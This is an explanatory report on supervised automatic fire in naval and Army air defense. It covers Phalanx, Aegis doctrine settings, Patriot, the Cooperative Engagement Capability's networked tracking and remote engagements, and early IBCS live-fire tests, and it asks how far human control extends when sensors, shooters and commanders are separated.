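# Networked air defense and the limits of automatic fire

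## Why militaries let machines fire in close-in defense

Air defense means finding and destroying hostile aircraft and missiles before they hit anything. People make most of the decisions. An officer studies a radar picture, judges that an object is hostile and orders a shot. But a missile in its last few miles may leave the crew less than a minute to respond, so armed forces may let a computer pick the target and fire while a person watches and can stop it. The practice is old and widespread. The US Navy tested Phalanx, a ship's gun that works this way, in 1977, and production began in 1978, according to GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes the automated features of 28 air defense systems.

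Networked air defense links the radars and launchers of many ships, aircraft and ground units, so that one unit can shoot at an object that only another has detected. The exception for automatic fire developed for a simpler case, in which a single ship or battery defends itself. To judge whether the exception also fits a network, readers need to know how a defense works when one crew does everything.

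### From radar echo to intercept

*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) divides a warship's defenses into parts that detect, parts that control and parts that engage. Detection begins with a radar, which sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. The main radar of Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, can search, follow more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

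One echo gives an object's position at one instant. The combat system has to work out which later echoes come from the same object, then use the series to calculate its speed and direction. The result is a track, the system's running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. Each track should correspond to one physical object, but Bath writes that this can fail when objects fly close together or maneuver unpredictably, when updates are slow, or when sensors have small constant errors that differ from one sensor to the next.

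Identification is harder because a radar echo shows an object's position much more clearly than its identity. IFF (identification friend or foe) is a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because neutral aircraft and friendly aircraft with broken transponders don't reply either. Crews therefore also consider flight paths, airline corridors, radar emissions and the enemy's likely weapons.

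A person or a computer then has to decide whether to fire. A US military specification for ship manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, lists the factors used to evaluate a threat: position relative to the defended zone, identity, course, speed and altitude. The computer also predicts where an interceptor would meet the target and checks that this point lies inside the weapon's engagement envelope, the space within which the weapon can intercept. Rain, sea clutter and guidance errors all change the envelope, according to an article on the naval affairs site CIMSEC.

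A track good enough for a warning is usually too coarse for a shot. Most weapons need a fire-control-quality track, which is accurate and recent enough to guide an interceptor. To get one, the radar must measure the target more often or with different pulses. After launch, the ship radios course corrections to the missile. Near the end of their flight, older naval missiles home on the reflection of a radar beam that the ship points at the target, while newer ones such as the SM-6 switch on their own radar.

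What a shot protects matters as much as how it works. Point defense protects one ship, vehicle or site against weapons coming at it; in Bath's shorthand, the shooter is the defended point. Area defense protects other units or a whole region. An aircraft carrier's own weapons are generally limited to point defense, while an Aegis destroyer does both, often with the same missiles. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, lists a close-in gun, short-range missiles and long-range missiles on the same Aegis ship. Above the individual ship, an area air defense commander normally directs defense across the theater, the region in which a campaign has one command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) prescribes central planning for this defense and leaves execution to the units.

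### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

*Hands on the Trigger*, a 2026 policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the weapons that can select and fire on targets by themselves in certain defined circumstances, though the three do so in different ways.

Phalanx is a 20-millimeter rotary gun with its own radar, used as a ship's last defense against missiles that get past all the others. In automatic mode, its computer searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, checks whether the target is destroyed, and stops firing. In manual mode, the computer recommends a shot and an operator fires. A land version, C-RAM, protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. C-RAM could also work without supervision, but US doctrine requires a person to authorize each engagement, according to *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, an article on combining people and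 machines in war. The same kind of gun is therefore given more autonomy at sea than on land, most likely because friendly aircraft come and go around a base all day.

Aegis offers finer control. Its crew writes doctrine statements, rules set in advance that tell the combat system which tracks to flag or engage, and with how much human action. (The word "doctrine" here has nothing to do with the manuals that tell an army how to fight.) *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, explains that they define "automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions." Scharre, in *Army of None* (2018), describes four settings, from most to least human involvement:

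- Manual: people work through each step of the engagement themselves.
- Semi-Auto: the computer prepares part of the firing solution, and a person decides whether to shoot.
- Auto SM: the computer prepares more of it, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
- Auto-Special: the computer fires at any track that meets the rule, unless a person intervenes.

Scharre watched a crew run all four modes in a simulator under Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS *Ramage*. A manual shot took well under a minute. Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and in Auto-Special the missiles launched within a few seconds. Even then, an officer kept his hand on a key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, which cuts the launchers off electrically, and he turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. In the last run, the crew let the computer fire and then destroyed the missile in flight.

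*Patriot*, a page by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Army's Patriot as a ground battery with a radar, a control station and several launchers. According to a 1987 U.S. Army field manual, engagement can be set to automatic or semiautomatic, and identification can separately be set to automatic or manual. In semiautomatic engagement, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorizes it, while in automatic engagement it fires unless an operator stops it.

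*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley thinks Safeguard was a poor model to follow, because the mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can steer it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode at all. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which came in too fast for people to work through each step.

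Scharre distinguishes Aegis from Patriot by whose judgment is built into the automation. An Aegis captain and his officers write and test their own rules for the waters they are entering. In 2003, the year Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, Patriot crews chose among modes whose rules engineers had written years earlier.

### How a rule becomes a shot

Real doctrine statements are secret, but an invented one shows the mechanism. Suppose a captain activates this rule in Auto-Special: *launch two missiles at any track that is within 15 nautical miles, faster than 400 knots, lower than 500 feet, silent to IFF, and on a heading that will bring it within 1 nautical mile of the ship.*

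Range, speed and altitude come straight from the track. The heading test takes a little trigonometry. If the object is at range R, and its course points away from the ship by an angle θ, then it will pass the ship at a distance of R × sin θ. Four objects, all 12 nautical miles away, give these results:

| Object | Speed (knots) | Altitude (feet) | Angle off the ship | Closest pass (nautical miles) | Answers IFF | Result |
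|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile aimed at this ship | 540 | 50 | 2° | 0.4 | No | Fires |
| Airliner | 460 | 33,000 | 1° | 0.2 | Yes | Holds |
| Missile aimed at another ship | 540 | 50 | 20° | 4.1 | No | Holds |
| Friendly jet, broken transponder | 480 | 300 | 1° | 0.2 | No | Fires |

The first missile would arrive in 80 seconds. The rule engages it in time but also fires on the friendly jet. A sailor who had heard the pilot report a dead transponder would hold fire, but the rule contains no test for that. Hawley calls this kind of automation "brittle" because it works on the cases its writers foresaw but cannot handle odd or ambiguous ones.

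If the captain raises the limit on the closest pass from 1 nautical mile to 5, the ship will also fire at missiles aimed at a neighboring ship, which turns a rule for point defense into a rule for area defense. The wider limit also covers every low, fast, silent aircraft that is only flying past within that distance.

To manage the risk, captains can use Auto-Special against cruise missiles and Auto SM against aircraft at the same time. Galluch told Scharre that officers and senior enlisted sailors start drafting the rules months before a deployment. On arrival, the crew tests them with the launchers disabled to see whether any local traffic would trigger them. After that, the rules normally stay switched off, and Galluch was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with none active.

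### Five conditions for automatic fire

The way armed forces build and use these systems suggests five conditions for accepting automatic fire, though no regulation lists them in one place. None of the three weapons meets all five perfectly.

1. The crew has only seconds to act. Phillips, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in the early 1980s, put the self-defense zone within 5 nautical miles of the ship. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, just under the speed of sound, crosses that distance in 31 seconds, and one flying three times as fast needs about 10. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a Navy article, accordingly describes Phalanx as a response faster than human reaction. Speed alone does not settle the matter, though, since Galluch's crew fired manually in less than a minute. What defeats a crew is often numbers. A saturation attack sends more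 weapons at once than the defender can handle one by one, and an Aegis watch is ten or twelve people who may also be controlling fighters and fighting off small boats. Galluch wanted a person in the decision as far as possible, but "there comes a time when you can get overwhelmed."

2. The targets are munitions. A missile carries no crew, and few other things fly low and fast straight at a warship. Hawley's early studies found Patriot's automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, because the lower airspace is cluttered and mistakes of identity come easily there. Against ballistic missiles he accepts that people cannot do without it. The equipment itself draws no such line: Phalanx can engage aircraft as well as missiles.

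3. The volume of space is small. Inside a few miles an object heading for the ship has few innocent explanations, and a mistaken shot can reach only what is nearby. Aegis puts this condition under strain, since the destroyer that carries Phalanx also carries missiles for defending ships well beyond its own self-defense zone.

4. One crew sees what it shoots at. On a single ship the radar, the computer, the launchers and the people are all in one hull. The crew knows which helicopter it has just launched and what the local air traffic looks like, and it can set that knowledge against the track. "Sees" is generous, because these people look at screens and already receive some tracks by radio from other units. But they know their own radar's habits, and Hawley credits the Navy's better record with Aegis partly to crews who use the system every day at sea.

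5. One commander can switch the system off. Only the captain may activate Aegis doctrine, or delegate that power to the officer on watch, and the delegation must be in writing. Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), argues that the captain's choice of rules is itself the act of judgment to which responsibility can attach, and that a warship, being slow and largely defensive, leaves time to make it. Patriot fits less well. Since 2003 the Air Force has held the engagement authority, the right to order a shot, for Patriot batteries. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask.

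Hawley also doubts how much the off switch helps. People are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and in his view an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever the manual requires. That objection applies to a lone ship as much as to a fleet. The Navy has responded with expensive training and captains with nearly two decades of experience. This is easier to arrange for one ship's control room than for every headquarters and launcher in a region.

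A destroyer with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, the US Navy's network for sharing radar data, can fire at a missile that its own radar has never detected. The missile may be heading for someone else, and the officer with authority over the shot may be on a third ship or ashore. US policy allows operator-supervised automatic fire for "local defense," a phrase that fits a ship protecting itself much more easily than it fits this arrangement. It is unclear whether the permission still applies when the sensor, the shooter and the commander are in different places.

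## How ships fire on another unit's radar track

A ship can fire on another ship's track only if that track is as current and precise as one from its own radar. For decades the Navy's radio links could not provide such tracks. On Link-11, which dates from the early 1960s, each ship calculated its own tracks, and the ship with the best track of an aircraft was supposed to report it to the others. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) traces the Navy program that tried to fix this arrangement and eventually produced the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC). The link graded tracks on seven levels, partly by how often the radar updated them. The first ship to report an aircraft kept reporting it until its own grade fell by two levels and another ship's grade was two levels higher. When Aegis joined the fleet in 1983 with a much better radar, this rule often kept Aegis data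 off the link.

The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University conceived CEC in the early 1970s, led its design, and ran the main trials, so much of the public technical record comes from the system's developer. That record is very good on how the network works but has few figures on how often it fails.

### Measurements instead of finished tracks

A finished track is a poor thing to send to someone who wants to shoot. It lags behind an object that turns, and if the reporting radar loses the object for a few seconds, everyone who relies on the report loses it too. CEC therefore sends the measurements from which tracks are made. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), APL's main description of the system, sets out the process:

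1. A ship's radar measures an object's range, bearing and elevation, and sometimes its Doppler shift, which reveals how fast it is approaching or receding. Once the ship has at least a tentative track, it passes each measurement to a dedicated computer, the Cooperative Engagement Processor. Replies to IFF queries go the same way.
2. A directional radio sends the measurement to the other units. Each antenna can point at only one partner at a time, so the units pair off for a fraction of a second, exchange data and change partners. Atomic clocks keep them in step.
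3. Each receiving processor converts the measurement into its own ship's coordinates, correcting for errors in where the two ships think they are.
4. The processor works out which object the measurement belongs to and adds it to that object's track, giving accurate measurements more weight than poor ones.
5. The processor hands the result, a composite track, to the ship's combat system for display and for guiding missiles.

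Every unit runs the same calculation on the same data, without a central computer, so they all produce the same composite tracks with the same track numbers. If a radio connection breaks, each unit works out the same new schedule, and the data travel through a third ship.

This design helps when one radar loses a missile. A hill, heavy jamming or sea clutter may hide the missile from one ship while another has a clear view from the side. On its own, the first ship would have to guess the missile's path from its last known speed and direction. With CEC, it can continue the track using the other ship's measurements.

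The units also share identification rules, which use speed, position relative to borders and airways, and IFF replies. One designated ship, the net control unit, can enter a set of rules that all the others apply. The ships then agree on an aircraft's identity, but they can still be wrong. Grant, who managed the CEC program at APL, concedes in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (2002) that the identity of many threat aircraft has to be inferred from suspicious behavior and the fact that they are not known friends.

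### How two radars make one good track

A radar measures distance much better than direction. It gets distance by timing an echo, which it can do very precisely. Its beam has some width, however, and a small error in angle becomes a large error in position at long range. An error of 0.3 degrees puts an object 40 kilometers away about 200 meters off to one side. A second radar tracking the object from another direction can correct this.

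Zinger and Krill (1997), in *Mountain Top*, describe the method as a "quality-weighted combination" of all the sources in a Kalman filter, a standard procedure for updating an estimate as new measurements arrive. The principle behind it is inverse-variance weighting. Each measurement gets a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. For two measurements x₁ and x₂ of the same quantity, the combined estimate is

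x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and its typical error is

σ = 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose radar A lies due west of a missile and radar B due south of it. Each has an error of 10 meters in range and 200 meters across the line of sight, so A is more accurate in the east-west direction and B in the north-south direction. In the east-west direction, A's weight is 1/10² = 0.01 and B's is 1/200² = 0.000025. A's measurement gets 99.75 percent of the total weight, and the combined error is 1 ÷ √0.010025, or 9.99 meters. The roles are reversed in the north-south direction.

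| Source | East-west error (meters) | North-south error (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| Radar A, west of the missile | 10 | 200 |
| Radar B, south of the missile | 200 | 10 |
| Plain average of the two | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted combination | 10 | 10 |

The plain average is less accurate than either radar alone in the direction that radar measures well. The weighted combination relies on each radar's measurement in that direction and gives almost no weight to its measurement in the direction it measures poorly.

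The gain depends on where the ships are. If both radars lay west of the missile, both would be imprecise in the same direction, and combining them would reduce the 200-meter error only to about 141 meters. Commanders who want good composite tracks therefore have a reason to spread their ships out.

The Kalman filter applies the same weighting over time. Between measurements, it predicts the object's position and treats that prediction as one more uncertain source. If the prediction has an error of 50 meters and a new measurement has an error of 10 meters, the filter moves its estimate 96 percent of the way from the prediction to the measurement.

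### What happens when the grids disagree

The formula assumes that errors are random and that the two radars measure from a common grid. Suppose ship B's navigation system places the ship 300 meters too far north. Every object B measures then appears 300 meters too far north as well. Since B supplies nearly all the north-south estimate, the composite track is wrong by 299 meters, while the formula still gives an error of 10 meters. Comparing B's readings with radar A's does little to reveal the problem, because A's north-south readings are uncertain by 200 meters and a 300-meter disagreement could easily be noise.

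A larger misalignment makes one missile appear as two tracks. If B's grid is off by 3 kilometers, the positions reported by the two radars are too far apart for noise to explain, so the software treats them as separate objects. A shifted grid can also place one aircraft's track on top of another's, and the software may merge them.

The Navy had long dealt with this problem. Lee and colleagues report that in the 1980s ships and aircraft knew their own positions only to within a few miles, and rotating radars were often misaligned with true north. A radar misaligned by 1 degree misplaces an aircraft 100 kilometers away by 1.7 kilometers. As a result, ships on Link-11 produced several tracks for a single aircraft or missile. Before CEC, APL wrote a program that automatically aligned the tracks. It matched at least 98 percent of tracks correctly and wrongly joined fewer than 1 percent.

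The correction, which the Navy calls gridlock, relies on objects that both ships can see. If twenty airliners all appear 300 meters farther north to ship B than to ship A, the ships' coordinate grids are misaligned. The software calculates the shift and rotation that best align the two pictures and applies them to everything else B reports. CEC does this with individual measurements and also uses navigation data and the measured directions between the ships' antennas. The method works best when both ships can see plenty of the same traffic.

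Networking also multiplies false alarms. Radars sometimes produce false tracks from waves or rain. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a false-track rate that is acceptable on one ship is often too high for a network, because every ship receives the false tracks from all the others. The CEC processor therefore screens the data further.

### From a cue to a full remote engagement

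A ship can use a composite track in several ways, and they differ in how much the ship's own radar still does.

| Use of the remote track | Tracks the target at launch | Guides the missile afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Cueing | The shooter's own radar | The shooter's own radar |
| Launching on remote data | Another unit's radar | The shooter's own radar, once it has found the target |
| Engage on remote | Another unit's radar | Another unit's radar, through the shooter's radio link to the missile |

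Cueing tells a ship where to point its radar. Normally a radar must detect an object several times before its computer treats it as real, because a lower threshold would let in too much noise. When another ship has located the object precisely, the radar can send a single pulse sequence at full power to the right spot and accept a much weaker echo. The combat system can start this automatically for any remote track that meets the ship's own criteria for a threat. The ship then engages on its own track, as it would without the network, but earlier.

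Launching on remote data saves more time, but the missile is in the air before the ship's own radar has found the target. If the radar fails to find it, the missile may be wasted.

In an engage-on-remote shot, the firing ship may never detect the target. It uses the composite track both to launch the missile and to radio course corrections to it. The shot depends on another ship's radar, so when the firing ship orders the engagement, the software automatically makes that radar measure the target more often.

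### Why the missile's seeker matters

A missile is hardest to guide remotely in the last few seconds of flight. The SM-2, the Navy's standard area-defense missile when CEC entered service, is an older type that homes on a radar beam reflected off the target. The radar that sends the beam, called the illuminator, is normally on the firing ship. In a remote engagement, the ship has to aim the illuminator at a target its own sensors cannot detect.

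Duhon (2002), in *Tactical Decision Aid for CEC Engage on Remote*, describes a planning program that shows how many things have to go right. For any point in space, it applies five tests in order, and the shot is possible only if all five succeed:

1. The other ship's radar holds the target in a firm track.
2. The firing ship can aim its illuminator accurately enough using the other ship's data.
3. Enough of the illuminator's energy reaches the missile after bouncing off the target.
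4. The missile's seeker is likely to find the target.
5. The target's Doppler shift sets it apart from the background.

Small alignment errors matter for the second test. For example, an illuminator beam 1 degree wide is about 700 meters across at 40 kilometers, so if the track is off by 300 meters, the target is already near the edge of the beam. The third test depends partly on the weather, because layers of moist air above the sea strengthen the beam at some heights and distances and weaken it at others.

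A missile with an active seeker, such as the SM-6, makes the second and third tests unnecessary. The network still has to bring the missile close enough for its seeker to find the target, but no ship has to illuminate the target. A ship's illuminator cannot reach a target below the horizon, however accurate the track, but the missile's seeker can because it looks down from nearby.

Duhon's program uses the five tests to map where a group of up to eight Aegis cruisers can hit a low-flying missile using each other's data. For each pair of ships, it checks a square 100 nautical miles on a side at intervals of 1 mile, or 10,201 points. If Eᵢⱼ is the set of points where ship i can hit the target using data from ship j, the area covered by ship i is the union of Eᵢⱼ over all the other ships, and the area covered by the group is the union of those areas. Each pair counts once in each direction,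 so three cruisers make six pairs and eight make 56. Each of these takes about a second to check, so a commander can move the ships on the screen and see within a minute how the coverage changes. Duhon lists seven ships that had the program on board.

In point defense, the engagement envelope surrounds the ship that fires. In a remote engagement, it also depends on where the second ship is and what its radar can detect. If the second ship sails away or switches off its radar, the first ship loses part of its envelope even if it has not moved, which affects any rule that refers to a weapon's reach.

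### Trials at sea and from a mountain

*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* calls APL's 1990 test of a CEC prototype at sea the first critical experiment of its kind. CEC became a formal Navy program in 1992, and in 1994 the Navy tested it with an entire carrier group. Five ships first tracked the dense air traffic off Virginia, then sailed to a range near Puerto Rico in June to fire at drones, some of which flew just above the sea, protected by heavy jamming.

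The first engage-on-remote shot took place there, between the cruisers USS *Anzio* and USS *Cape St. George*. According to the article's text, *Anzio* fired using *Cape St. George*'s data, although a caption to the radar display reverses the roles. The test was deliberately easy, with the drone flying high. The Navy kept the firing ship from contributing its own radar data to force it to use the other ship's. Harder trials followed, and the missiles came within lethal distance of their targets in "almost all cases." The article does not report how many missiles the ships fired or how many missed.

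None of this reached beyond the horizon of the firing ship's illuminator. To reach farther, the Navy needed a radar and an illuminator high above the sea. The available equipment was too heavy for an aircraft, so in January and February 1996 engineers set it up on a mountain on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, 3,800 feet above the sea, while the cruiser USS *Lake Erie* waited offshore. The horizon is about 75 nautical miles away from that height, compared with about 9 from an antenna 50 feet above the water.

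Zinger and Krill describe each step. The ship and the mountain site first aligned their grids on aircraft that both could detect. A drone flew out 80 nautical miles, turned back and descended. A search radar on the mountain found it, and both CEC units calculated the same track. The ship ordered the engagement, which prompted a more accurate radar on the mountain to lock on. The ship launched an SM-2 and steered it by radio, using the mountain's data. Near the end, the mountain's illuminator lit up the drone and the missile homed on the reflection. APL calls this arrangement "forward pass."

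All three shots succeeded, and the first hit the drone directly. But they were careful demonstrations, each against a single slow drone. The engineers had already tested the radars and the missile's seeker against the planned flight paths. They had also fitted the missile with an extra filter, because an illuminator pointed steeply down at the sea produces stronger reflections from the waves.

The third shot nearly failed because reflections from the sea were canceling out the drone's echo when the ship ordered the engagement, and the mountain's tracking radar could not find it. The CEC unit on the mountain signaled that it could not supply the data. By the time an operator on the ship gave the order again, the drone had flown into a clearer patch, and the missile hit it. A real attacker might not have left time for a second attempt.

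Later in the same trials, three cruisers made five more successful engage-on-remote shots against drones at higher altitudes. In one test, *Anzio* and *Cape St. George* used *Lake Erie*'s radar to fire at two drones. In another, *Anzio* alone hit two drones using *Lake Erie*'s data. The Navy also simulated a tactic in which a ship with its radar off waits near the enemy's expected route and fires using data from a ship farther back. The Army took part only by simulating Patriot shots, and it later built its own network, IBCS.

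The Navy turned the idea behind Mountain Top into an operational system called Naval Integrated Fire Control-Counter Air (NIFC-CA). It replaces the mountain with an E-2D Hawkeye, a carrier-based radar plane equipped with CEC, and the SM-2 with the SM-6. Since the SM-6 carries its own radar, the plane only has to track the target and needs no heavy illuminator. In a 2016 test in New Mexico, a Marine Corps F-35B, a fighter designed for other work, supplied the track for an SM-6 fired from a land site that stands in for an Aegis ship.

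### What independent testers have found

The Navy's operational testers, who are separate from the developers, judged the ship version of CEC effective and suitable for combat in 2001. Grant calls such unconditional acceptance unusual for a system of this size. In a February 2001 stress test, eleven units maintained 800 to 1,000 tracks for four hours across an area of 700 by 800 nautical miles. The Department of Defense's acquisition report *CEC MSAR* (2023) dates full-rate production of the ship version to 2002.

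That verdict applies to the ships and software of 2001. The Navy has since replaced much of the software on Aegis ships and installed CEC on new classes, and each combination of ship and software needs its own test. The fiscal 2023 edition of *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, the entry on the program by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), reports that operational testing of CEC on the newer Aegis cruisers and destroyers began that year. The following year's entry, however, records no operational test of CEC on Aegis ships. DOT&E expected the Navy to finish that testing on a cruiser in fiscal 2026. It lacked the data to judge whether CEC was effective on Aegis ships, *Zumwalt*-class destroyers or *Ford*-class carriers.

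A network is harder to test than a gun because the test needs several working ships in the same place at the same time. In December 2023 the Navy tested CEC on a *Zumwalt* destroyer, but equipment failed on another unit that was due to take part, and the testers could not evaluate how well the ships shared data. DOT&E also refused to approve the overall test plan because the Navy had not matched it with the resources to carry it out. The version on the E-2D, the plane at the center of NIFC-CA, had still not undergone tests that DOT&E recommended in 2020.

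DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the Navy began testing the newer Aegis software against cyberattack aboard the destroyer USS *Frank E. Petersen Jr.* DOT&E counts CEC among the main components of the Aegis combat system, but a cybersecurity test provides little evidence of how well one ship fires on another's track.

The lack of test data does not prove that CEC has a fault. CEC passed its evaluation in 2001, and the trials of the 1990s show that firing on another unit's track is physically possible. These results do not establish how often today's ships would hit, or misidentify, a target that only another unit can see.

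### Can a remote track set off automatic fire?

A rule in Auto-Special, the most automatic Aegis setting, may test range, speed, altitude, heading and IFF replies. A composite track supplies all of these, and APL designed CEC so that a combat system could treat remote data like its own. On engineering grounds, a missile that only another ship can detect could therefore trigger the rule.

The APL accounts do not go that far. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* describes much automation around the shot: the cue to a ship's radar, the faster updates from the other ship, the routing of data and the shared rules for identification. It also describes engagement rules that the net control unit can activate for the whole force, but these produce only "automated engagement recommendations" for each ship. Zinger and Krill likewise describe a function that prevents two ships from wasting missiles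 on the same target. Once an operator has enabled it, the function responds to the first ship's order to engage by dropping the target from the other ship's immediate list, but it does not order engagements itself.

In the 1996 trial where the radar lost the drone, a person repeated the order. Neither article describes a doctrine statement that launches on a remote track without such an order, or reports that the Navy forbids or blocks one. The articles therefore leave open whether ships can launch this way. The answer may be in software settings, fleet orders or the secret doctrine statements themselves.

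*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* describes remote engagement as "essentially transparent to the combat system operators," meaning that they work much as they would with their own ship's radar. CEC requires no additional operator, and in the 1990s trials it reduced the workload of the existing ones, which helps in a saturation attack. But a crew's familiarity with its own radar is less useful when the track comes from another ship. Operators can call up a separate CEC display to see which radars are contributing.

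## How the Army's IBCS separates radars, launchers and operators

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects radars, launchers and control posts separately to a common network, so a launcher may have no radar of its own, and the soldiers who fire it may be many kilometers away. A ship that uses CEC, by contrast, has its own radar, launchers and crew, and can keep fighting alone if it loses its connection. Northrop Grumman, an American defense company, makes IBCS, and the Army is installing it first in its Patriot units.

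### The closed Patriot battery

The Army began developing Patriot in the 1960s to shoot down aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The name stands for Phased Array Tracking Radar to Intercept on Target, and the whole battery depends on its radar. Portal Obronny (2026), a Polish defense news site, describes the traditional battery as a closed loop. The radar sends its data to one control station, which commands only the launchers assigned to that battery. A battalion post coordinates several batteries, each with its own loop.

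The radar covers a sector rather than the full circle. If the sector is 120 degrees wide, a base needs at least three radars to cover every direction. A cruise missile that flies around the edge of the sector can reach fully loaded launchers that have no track to fire on. The launchers also lose their track if a hill blocks the radar's view or if the radar is hit, and an enemy has good reason to attack the radar first.

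The closed loop also makes faults easier to find, because when a track looks wrong, the fault can be in only a few places and the crew knows them all.

### Operations centers, relays and interface kits

IBCS replaces the control station with an engagement operations center, which houses the main computers and communications equipment. According to DOT&E, soldiers direct the radars and control engagements from these centers. Batteries and battalions use the same kind of center. Patriot equipment and the Sentinel, a smaller air-surveillance radar, predate the network, so the Army fits them with interface kits. Mobile relays carry data between the components, and all of this equipment together forms the Integrated Fire Control Network.

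If one IBCS relay fails, the others route data around it. Williams (2026), the technical director of the Army office that manages IBCS, calls this a "self-healing mesh network" in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*. He sums up the system's purpose as "any sensor, best weapon," meaning that soldiers should be able to pick the most suitable weapon for a target, whichever radar found it.

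In one test in 2020, four radars and three launchers shared a network, which allowed up to 4 × 3 = 12 radar-launcher pairs. In closed batteries there would have been only three, because each launcher could have used only its own battery's radar. The real number on the network is lower than 12, because hills block some radars, some launchers are out of reach, and not every radar can supply a fire-control-quality track. The network helps the Army make better use of the interceptors and radars it has but, as Portal Obronny points out, it doesn't improve the interceptor itself.

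The larger gain is in surviving an attack. If each radar has a 30 percent chance of being knocked out, a closed battery has a 30 percent chance of losing the use of all its launchers. With three networked radars that cover the same approach and fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent.

But radars on one network may not fail independently, because they share software and relays. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a cyberattack, a software fault or heavy jamming disables the whole network, the total risk rises to 1 − (0.95 × 0.973), or about 7.6 percent. That is still far better than 30 percent, but most of the remaining risk comes from the network.

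IBCS can also move work from a destroyed command post to another one. The surviving post may have the tracks and the launchers, but its officers also need engagement authority. Commanders have to decide in advance who receives that authority when a post is lost, an issue that seldom arises in a closed battery.

### One cruise missile from detection to intercept

The clearest public account of an engagement comes from a limited user test, in which ordinary soldiers operate a system before the Army decides whether to produce it. Roque reports in *US Army's IBCS network cruising through limited user test* that soldiers fired the first live shots on August 13, 2020, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The network had two Patriot and two Sentinel radars, three Patriot launchers, four operations centers and seven relays within a 50-kilometer area.

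Two drones simulating cruise missiles maneuvered low through a mountain range toward the defended sites. No single ground radar can track such a target the whole way, because the mountains keep blocking the radar's view. During the attack, the testers jammed one relay to take it off the network.

For one of the two missiles, the engagement ran roughly like this:

| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
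|---|---|---|
| Detection | A radar picks up the missile and sends its data over the relays | Software, once soldiers have positioned the radars and set their tasks |
| Tracking | IBCS combines the data from all the radars into one composite track | Software |
| Identification | The track receives a label as a hostile cruise missile | Software and soldiers, in shares that the published accounts leave unclear |
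| Choice of weapon | IBCS calculates an engagement solution and displays it | Software recommends |
| Order to fire | A soldier carries out the proposed solution | Soldier decides |
| Flight | IBCS controls the interceptor on its way to the target | Software |

Northrop Grumman itself says that in the later stages, IBCS computed the solutions and soldiers executed them. Both interceptors were PAC-3s, a type of Patriot missile with an active seeker, and both hit.

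It is harder to say whether the software or the soldier identifies the target. General Mike Murray, then head of the command responsible for Army modernization, told reporters that the command-and-control system had "identified, classified, and passed a track to the right shooter." According to an Army account of a later test, the soldiers identified the missiles. Both can be true if the software proposes an identity and a soldier accepts it. But a soldier who approves a shot at a track that the software has already labeled hostile makes a smaller decision than one who judges the track himself, and the difference matters most when the label is wrong.

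Soldiers gave the order to fire in this test, but Williams describes a possible use of IBCS in which they might not. After an enemy launch, he writes, the network could pass the missile's path and launch point to other weapons "for automated engagement or rapid-human decision." He doesn't explain which systems would fire automatically or who could stop them, and the Army has so far only prototyped the link to offensive weapons. Still, the older Patriot control station already offers an automatic mode, and there is no obvious technical reason why a network that carries Patriot's tracks and launch orders couldn't offer one too, so it would take a rule or a setting to prevent it.

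Northrop Grumman also wants to improve the artificial intelligence in IBCS, according to Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System*. The article describes the system's present role as decision support, including advice on which weapons to use. Better advice would not change who makes the last two decisions in the table, but it would give soldiers fewer reasons to disagree with it.

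### Live-fire tests from 2020 to 2025

On August 20, 2020, a week after the first shots, the Army tried a harder combination, launching a drone and a Black Dagger, a target that imitates a short-range ballistic missile, at almost the same time. According to Roque in *US Army wrapping up ‘successful' IBCS limited user test*, the Army planned to fire one older PAC-2 interceptor at the drone and two PAC-3s of different models at the Black Dagger. The PAC-2 hit the drone and one PAC-3 hit the Black Dagger, but the other PAC-3, the newer MSE model, never left its launcher.

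When the investigation had only just begun, Colonel Phil Rottenborn, the Army's project manager, said that IBCS appeared to have worked as expected and that he suspected an error in the missile. The failure made no difference that day, but two interceptors are assigned because one may miss. If each has an 80 percent chance of hitting, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent.

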